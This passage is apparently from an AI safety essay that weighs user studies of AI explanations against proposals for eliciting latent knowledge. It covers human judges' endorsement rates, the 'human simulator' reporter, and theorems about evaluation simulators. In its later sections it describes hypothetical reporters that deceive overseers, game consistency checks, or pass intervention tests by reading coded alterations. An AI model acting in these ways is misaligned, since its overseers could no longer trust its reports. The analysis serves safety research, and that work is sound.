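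The questions may also have put the tools at a disadvantage. For each question, the researchers wrote one wrong option that would look right to someone glancing at the charts. In at least one question, the group without tools saw the relevant chart only if they opened the hint. But participants with dashboards used as many hints as the group without tools and still did badly.

In an exploratory analysis of their later experiment, Kaur and colleagues found that prior experience with machine learning or interpretability tools did not stop people from settling for a good-enough answer. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, more experienced people read the charts better. The later experiment measured whether people reached correct conclusions about the model and its data, which is closer to what a judge of translations would need to do.

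### Ordinary users with experience of AI

Some laypeople also know more about AI than others. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They answered, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had mattered, presented in a highlighted table, a bar chart or written text.

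The text was highly persuasive to people who said they had no experience with AI, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. The table shows how often people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer.

| Experience and explanation | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 1.05 |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 1.38 |
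| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | 0.90 |

Text misled inexperienced people most, and bar charts misled experienced people most, although both formats gave the same information. With a bar chart, experienced people were slightly more likely to switch when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Experience seems to have changed which explanations misled people rather than protecting them in general.

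Spillner and colleagues did not test these percentages individually, and some of the subgroups are probably small. They analysed the data this way only after finding that participants had paid little attention to the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check did not follow it. Their statistical model does support one part of the result, that text had a significantly weaker effect on switching among people with AI experience.

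Across all formats, experienced people switched to wrong advice 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for inexperienced people. They also switched to right advice slightly less often (47.1% compared with 51.0%). The likelihood ratio, which is the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice, was 1.46 for experienced people and 1.27 for inexperienced people. Experience may therefore have made people somewhat better at judging the suggestions as well as more sceptical.

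Ehsan and colleagues also compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, though for different reasons. In Levy and colleagues' test, people who often used AI tools were not detectably better or worse at reading reasoning text.

### Instruction and practice

Short lessons can improve people's decisions. In 2020, Lai and colleagues built tutorials from models that detect fake hotel reviews, to teach people the patterns the models had learned. People who took the tutorials classified more reviews correctly, with or without help from the model during the task. Tutorials based on simple models helped more than those based on more accurate but more complicated ones. People can therefore learn something useful from a model, but a person could learn a good rule for spotting fakes without knowing how the model uses it.

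Chiang and Yin (2022) gave laypeople short lessons in machine learning and then measured how much they relied on a model. An interactive lesson about the specific model reduced overreliance among people who were already good at the task but made no difference to people who were bad at it. This fits the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made an answer easier to check. A lesson on a model's weaknesses may teach people when to be suspicious, but they still need another way to find the right answer.

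Researchers can also change how people use an AI system instead of teaching them about it. According to Spillner and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs that made people think before relying on an AI system, including one that required them to make their own decision before seeing its suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less.

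Making people decide first also has drawbacks. In Spillner and colleagues' analysis of 283 people who had all decided first, participants still abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 34% of cases, and kept a wrong answer in about half the cases where the AI was right. The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it.

Practice with feedback has produced modest results so far. Explanations still did not reliably improve accuracy in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, and many of Baer and colleagues' participants still predicted poorly. Both experiments were short and gave feedback on the answer or the AI's label, but not on which explanations were faithful, so participants had no chance to learn what an unfaithful one tends to look like.

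### Chess grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They looked for patterns in its activations that corresponded to ideas absent from human play, and kept those that another program could learn from examples.

They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters in three steps:

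1. The grandmasters chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept.
2. They studied the moves that AlphaZero would have played in those positions.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concept.

All four players chose better moves in the last step than in the first. With so small a group, luck or practice could explain the improvement. They were also among the strongest players in the world, so the result may not extend to people who know less about a subject.

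This study differs from most of the others in its measure. The researchers compared the grandmasters' moves with AlphaZero's rather than relying on the grandmasters' opinions of whether a concept made sense or whether they had understood it. This makes the test a kind of forward simulation, in which merely feeling that they understood a concept would not have improved the players' results.

The method also did not require putting the concepts into words. The grandmasters saw positions and moves and worked out the idea themselves, so they could have learned to play like AlphaZero in those positions through a different idea from the one in its activations. Similarly, some of Baer and colleagues' participants may have predicted an AI's labels while holding a false theory of how it worked.

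The grandmasters' better moves don't show that they could judge whether a description of AlphaZero's concepts is accurate, because someone might play the right move and still accept a wrong description of why AlphaZero plays it. To test their judgment, researchers would have to write true and false descriptions of each concept and count how often the grandmasters endorsed each kind.

None of these studies taught people a model's concepts over months and then scored their endorsements against a known truth. Schut and colleagues taught concepts but did not score endorsements. Han and colleagues compared people's ratings with a stated degree of faithfulness, but their lesson was about butterflies and each participant saw only four images per task. A longer study would need a model whose internal workings the researchers at least partly understood. Researchers could start with the models used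 to test activation oracles and write both true and slightly wrong descriptions of the secrets planted in them.

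## What the studies imply for endorsement as the test of a correct translation

Nobody has tested well-taught judges on translations of an AI's knowledge, so applying the user studies to the proposal requires an argument. Christiano and colleagues instead supposed that people could learn a great deal with help from AI, and asked how the reporter could still go wrong.

They work by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The situation needn't be likely, because they want a method that works however the AI thinks. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but give little evidence of how often it would.

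### Giving people the AI's knowledge

A human simulator can pass its training because the people who label the scenes know less than the predictor. One remedy is to teach those people. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that help the labelers run experiments, consider new hypotheses and learn whatever they are missing. For the sake of argument, they assume that the assistants are honest and capable. The labelers could then label harder scenes correctly, and a reporter that repeated what an untaught person would believe would get those scenes wrong.

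The breaker replies that people may still learn too slowly. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, while people learn through something like science. Either method could be more efficient for a given piece of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues suggest that training a stronger version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could take far fewer resources than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

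"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also sets the goal of a reporter that adds little to the cost of training the predictor, so that developers have no economic reason to leave it out. On that budget, the vault's owners might never learn everything the predictor knows. A reporter could learn to say what the best-taught people would believe, answer correctly about every training scene, and still miss a theft that exploited something those people had not learned.

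People could instead adopt whatever model of the world gradient descent finds. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that lets them make the best predictions. But the best model for predicting video may not include diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could predict every frame and still not know whether someone had robbed them.

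The model might also keep a part called "diamond" but change what it stands for. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. Someone who had learned to think in the AI's terms could then sincerely endorse "the diamond is in the vault" and mean something unrelated to the diamond.

They don't conclude that translation is hopeless, since it may be easier to understand a model than to discover it. They compare the owners to people who receive the code of our universe from the aliens simulating it, along with the program that turns the code into video. Science might take tens of thousands of years to discover those rules. With the code running next to a video of ourselves walking around and talking, we might need only a few years to find out which parts correspond to the world we know. The right match might then "click into place".

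But they also want to describe "how they would recognize that a correspondence is actually correct". They don't expect anyone to have time to carry out this procedure, but they want to convince themselves that a team of people with AI helpers could eventually do it. Saying that people would endorse the right translation states the outcome of such a procedure but not its steps.

The sense that a translation clicks is a feeling, as is the sense of having understood a system, which did not predict students' accuracy in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The feeling that a translation clicks would be useful evidence only if it came more often with correct translations than with wrong ones.

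### From the user studies to better-informed judges

The case against relying on endorsement, even from well-taught people, runs as follows:

1. Endorsement can identify the right translation only if people endorse it much more readily than the wrong translations that compete with it.
2. In experiments, people have endorsed true items only a little more often than false ones.
3. Judging a translation of an AI's knowledge is at least as hard as the tasks in those experiments.
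4. More time, more knowledge or more judges would not close the gap.
5. Developers would favour translations that people approve of, and so end up with more false ones that are convincing.

The claim about experiments is too broad. The evidence supports a narrower one, that people are bad at telling true items from false ones unless they have some way to check them. When people had little besides an explanation to go on, likelihood ratios for accepting answers mostly fell between 1 and 1.5. The nearest equivalent in the test by Levy and colleagues, which concerned the model's reasoning, was 1.23. But the ratio was 7.3 when judges heard two opposing debaters and could see which quotations were genuine.

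The studies are also an imperfect basis for the claim about difficulty, because most of them scored answers, not translations. The rates could be worse for translations, since participants could usually look at the X-ray or the passage, whereas the vault's owners have a video that a thief may have faked. But they could also be better, because the owners could study the predictor itself, and few participants could do that with the models in their experiments.

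Christiano and colleagues also limit themselves to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and set aside cases where the right answer is unclear. The owners would understand the reporter's answers but would struggle to tell whether they matched what the predictor had inferred. No study has measured how often people judge this correctly.

A translation would also face more scrutiny than a single explanation, because the owners could ask the reporter thousands of questions. Many wrong translations would fail on some of them. Suppose a translation decides whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether two values inside the predictor are equal. If those values represent something else, its answers will soon be nonsense. But a human simulator would not fail this way. It gives the answers that people would reach themselves, so asking it more questions would only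 produce more endorsements.

The hardest objection to answer from these studies is that their participants were mostly lay people who spent minutes on a task, not years. Levy and colleagues found that slower readers were no more accurate, but they did not assign anyone extra time. Spillner and colleagues found that experience with AI did not consistently protect people from being misled, though the grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's concepts is more encouraging. Years of study could still produce much better judges.

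Training may not make people's endorsement a reliable test of a correct translation, because they would need feedback on which of their judgments were wrong. A radiologist can get that feedback from biopsies and later scans, but someone learning to judge translations can get it only for models whose correct translation somebody already knows.

Adding judges helps only if their mistakes are independent, and the readers in Levy and colleagues' study often made the same mistake. The researchers also deliberately avoided wrong options designed to trick people, so their test involved no pressure to deceive. Rewarding a reporter for human approval would add that pressure.

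### One faithful translation among eleven

Suppose researchers have eleven candidate translations, only one of them faithful, and show a reader one at random. The chance that it is faithful is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

For illustration, suppose she endorses faithful translations 75% of the time and unfaithful ones 58.3% of the time, the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers with a supporting explanation in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. The chance that an endorsed candidate is faithful would then be

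(1 × 0.75) ÷ (1 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.583) ≈ 11%

The endorsement raises the chance that the candidate is faithful by about two percentage points. If the reader saw all eleven candidates, she would endorse about six of the unfaithful ones on average. Even with a likelihood ratio of 10, which would be remarkable by the standards of the experiments, an endorsed candidate would have only a 50% chance of being faithful.

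| Unfaithful candidates competing with one faithful one | Chance of being faithful before endorsement | After endorsement, ratio 1.29 | After endorsement, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 91% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 9.1% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a large neural network. Christiano and colleagues expect trouble where a familiar human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the model's internals, because a reporter could then easily "make up" the structure that researchers are looking for. In that case, there would be many unfaithful candidates.

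A panel of readers could in principle do much better than one reader. If their mistakes were independent, ten endorsements of the same candidate would multiply its odds of being correct by about 12, raising the chance from 9% to 55%. The gain would be much smaller if the readers made the same mistakes, because later endorsements would add little evidence to the first.

Endorsement is therefore weak evidence, and it is most useful late in the process, after other checks have removed most of the unfaithful candidates. Objections may also be stronger evidence than approvals, as they were in the experiment by Park and colleagues. At the borrowed rates, a rejection would lower a candidate's chance of being faithful from 9.1% to 5.7%.

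### Endorsement as a reward

The example assumes that researchers choose a candidate without regard to its popularity, but a developer who rewards endorsement selects for popularity. Suppose a large panel endorses the faithful translation 75% of the time, eight of the unfaithful ones 50% of the time, and the other two 91.5% of the time. The unfaithful candidates still average 58.3%, but a developer who keeps the most popular candidate will always keep an unfaithful one. Training searches through far more than eleven candidates, so it is more likely to find an unfaithful translation that people endorse more often than the faithful one. The experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues suggest that this can happen, since training or selection for approval made wrong answers more persuasive.

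Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this worry into mathematics. In their model, an evaluator rewards a system whenever its answer matches the evaluator's own best guess. A system is honest if it gives the answer that it considers most probable. It is an evaluation simulator, their generalisation of the human simulator, if it gives the answer that the evaluator considers most probable. They prove two results:

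- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every system that is fully capable of earning the reward is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This applies to any training method that is indifferent between systems that perform equally well in training.

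Friedl and colleagues' result about predictable mistakes follows closely from how they set up the reward, which a system earns by repeating a predictable mistake rather than correcting it. They point out that random mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact. But the user studies suggest that people's mistakes are not random, and a system could learn to exploit tendencies such as overlooking missing steps.

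The result about a perfect training record should worry careful developers more. In the example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and all her labels in the training data are right. A system trained on them could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what she would say about it. Both would score perfectly in training, and they would differ only on code with faults too subtle for her to notice.

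The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its theorems support. The second theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, not that it probably will, and it doesn't cover methods that favour some successful systems over others. Christiano and colleagues tried several such methods. One was to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while a direct translator needs only the links between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the complexity of a person's thinking is fixed, while the links become more complicated as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the human simulator.

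Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so there is nothing to translate. Rewarding endorsement can therefore go wrong even without the translation problem the proposal is meant to solve.

### Endorsement as the definition of a correct translation

User studies cannot refute endorsement as the definition of a correct translation, because a defender can always answer that the people who endorsed a false explanation were not suitably informed. Such definitions are sometimes reasonable. A common account of colour holds that a thing is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light, and the fact that people misjudge colours in dim rooms does not refute it.

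The account of colour is usable because we can describe normal light without first deciding which things are red. The corresponding condition for a translation is that the judge has learned how the AI represents the world. A defender could define this learning either by the procedure the judge follows or by its result.

A procedure might be five years of study with certain tools and teachers. What people would endorse afterwards is then a question of fact, and the user studies give some reason to expect that they would endorse certain translations because of how the translations read. If those included the human simulator's translations, the definition would make its answer about the stolen diamond correct, just as it would if ordinary viewers were the judges.

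The condition can be defined by its result, so that the judge must have *correctly* learned how the AI represents the world. This excludes judges misled by a bad lesson. But a correct lesson has to connect the AI's concepts to ones the judge already has, and that connection is most of the translation she is supposed to judge. Deciding whether the lesson is correct would therefore require another standard.

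The defender could reply that the lesson need not contain a translation, since the grandmasters improved without one. A judge might similarly learn the predictor's concepts by repeatedly predicting its behaviour and checking her predictions against what it does. This is the most promising version of the proposal, because it gives her something to learn from besides other people's approval. But it relies heavily on successful prediction as evidence that she has learned the concepts, and someone may predict an AI well while holding a false theory of it.

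Endorsement is more plausible as a definition of a correct translation where the facts leave the answer open. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields, and people who ask it whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago. If somebody has replaced the chair piece by piece in the meantime, the answer may well depend on what people would say on reflection. But the chair looks the same because somebody chose matching pieces, and it would still be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Whether a thief has taken the diamond is also a question of fact, and the owners' reflection would not change the answer.

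Even with a satisfactory definition, the owners would have to use real judges to estimate what ideal judges would endorse. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 contest proposals for eliciting latent knowledge, describes an approach in which developers train a system on verdicts from a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extends the series to an evaluator who is always right. But the system might learn to imitate an evaluator who is only somewhat better than the best one in training and who still misses some kinds of tampering. If imitating that evaluator is simpler than translating, nothing in the training favours translating instead.

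User studies measure the judges at the start of the series, since nobody can recruit those at the end. They matter to any such attempt because they can reveal which of the early judges' mistakes the system would have to learn to avoid.

### Checks that do not rest on approval

Several checks put something other than a judge's impression in charge of the result.

| Check | What researchers do | What decides the result |
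|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Alter some translations and see whether judges notice | The record of what they altered |
| Predictions under intervention | Change part of the model and compare what happens with what the translation implied | The model's behaviour |
| Hidden known answers | Hide a fact in a model or a scene, then ask the reporter about it | What they hid |
| Consistency across inputs | Compare the reporter's answers about many related scenes | Whether the answers fit together |

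Planting errors in translations tests the judges rather than the translations themselves. It would supply the missing likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely judges are to endorse a correct translation than a faulty one. That makes it the natural check to run before trusting anyone's endorsement, but the result would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Predictions under intervention are what the lender's engineer relied on when she changed the postcode. One of the prize-winning proposals in ARC's contest adapts the idea to the reporter:

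1. Researchers ask the reporter a question, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
2. They find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give a different answer.
3. They recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the part they changed, and ask the reporter other questions.
4. A person judges whether the new answers are plausible.

The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that could pass without translating anything. It monitors one part of the predictor for alterations and treats any it finds as a coded message specifying which situation to imagine. It then answers as a person imagining that situation would. The answers look sensible even though the alteration did not change the predictor's representation of the diamond. The last step also makes human approval a factor again.

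Researchers could test a translation against the predicted video instead of asking people to endorse it. If a translation says that certain activations represent the diamond, removing them should change the predicted video. This is a better test because it depends on the predictor's behaviour. Unfortunately, activations that represent only the *picture* of a diamond would pass too, since removing them would also remove the diamond from the video.

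ARC found the same weakness in proposals to reward a reporter for helping people predict future video. The human simulator bases its answers on the predicted video, so those answers would help people predict the video better than the truth would. A prediction can distinguish the two reporters only if it concerns something the camera doesn't show.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's calculation, since the predicted video comes last and the diamond's location should come earlier. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to detect the theft. Once the robber controls the camera, the owners are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the diamond will be stolen. What people will believe is therefore available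 earlier in the calculation than the truth.

Hidden known answers avoid this difficulty because someone knows the truth from the start. In one version, a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. The observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that repeats the observer's belief will get this scene wrong.

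A reporter that reasons like a tireless observer, however, could check all hundred flaws and get every such scene right. It would still miss an attack that no person could have planned, such as one that corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that human physics doesn't cover. The same limit applies to simulated worlds where researchers know everything that happens. ARC worries that such simulations would be very hard to make realistic, and that a reporter might translate honestly in them but not in the real world.

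Known answers are therefore more useful for identifying bad reporters than for confirming good ones. They are also more informative if developers keep some of them out of training. Christiano and colleagues would like to train reporters on weaker data and then test them against overseers whose knowledge played no part in the training. The trainers would then know less than they need to, like the owners, but the overseers could still check the answers. Friedl and colleagues likewise recommend testing methods on models with hidden knowledge.

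Researchers can check a reporter's consistency without knowing the correct answers. They might compare two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with invisible tampering. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, its answers probably reflect what people can see. Christiano and colleagues hope that this works somewhat like questioning suspects separately. The reporter has no information about which scenes researchers will compare, so truthful answers may be the easiest to keep consistent.

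In a subtler example, when a robber comes, the vault's system has a 1% chance of stopping the theft and a 1% chance of faking a reassuring video. If the system repeatedly reads the same location in memory, which looks harmless, the chance of a faked video rises to 49%. The predictor's calculations reflect this, but the owners don't know that the habit matters.

In scenes with this habit, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who sees the diamond safe thinks it equally likely that the system stopped the robber or faked the video, so the human simulator reports a 25% chance of each across all these scenes. It almost never reports both together, although two unrelated events that each happened in 25% of scenes would coincide in about 6%. The direct translator reports a faked video in 49% of scenes and a successful defence in 1%, and its answers show no sign that one excludes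 the other. Researchers could therefore penalise reporters whose answers exclude each other the way a person's rival explanations of the same video do.

The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent. It could start from what a person would believe, work out which patterns the researchers will look for, and adjust its answers to push those patterns in the opposite direction. With a very large predictor, this might take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because several different stories can usually be consistent, so consistency alone probably can't determine the truth. But they call the argument "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still give honest reporters a large advantage.

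Agreement between several reporters is also a poor test of a correct translation. If developers train many reporters and keep those that agree with the rest, they will favour human simulators whenever those are in the majority. Christiano and colleagues advise anyone who had to supervise a powerful AI with little preparation to train a varied set of reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering, even if all the others report that the diamond is safe. A lone alarm that no human observer would have raised is more likely to come from a reporter that is translating than from a human simulator. The advice stops working once developers reward reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing.
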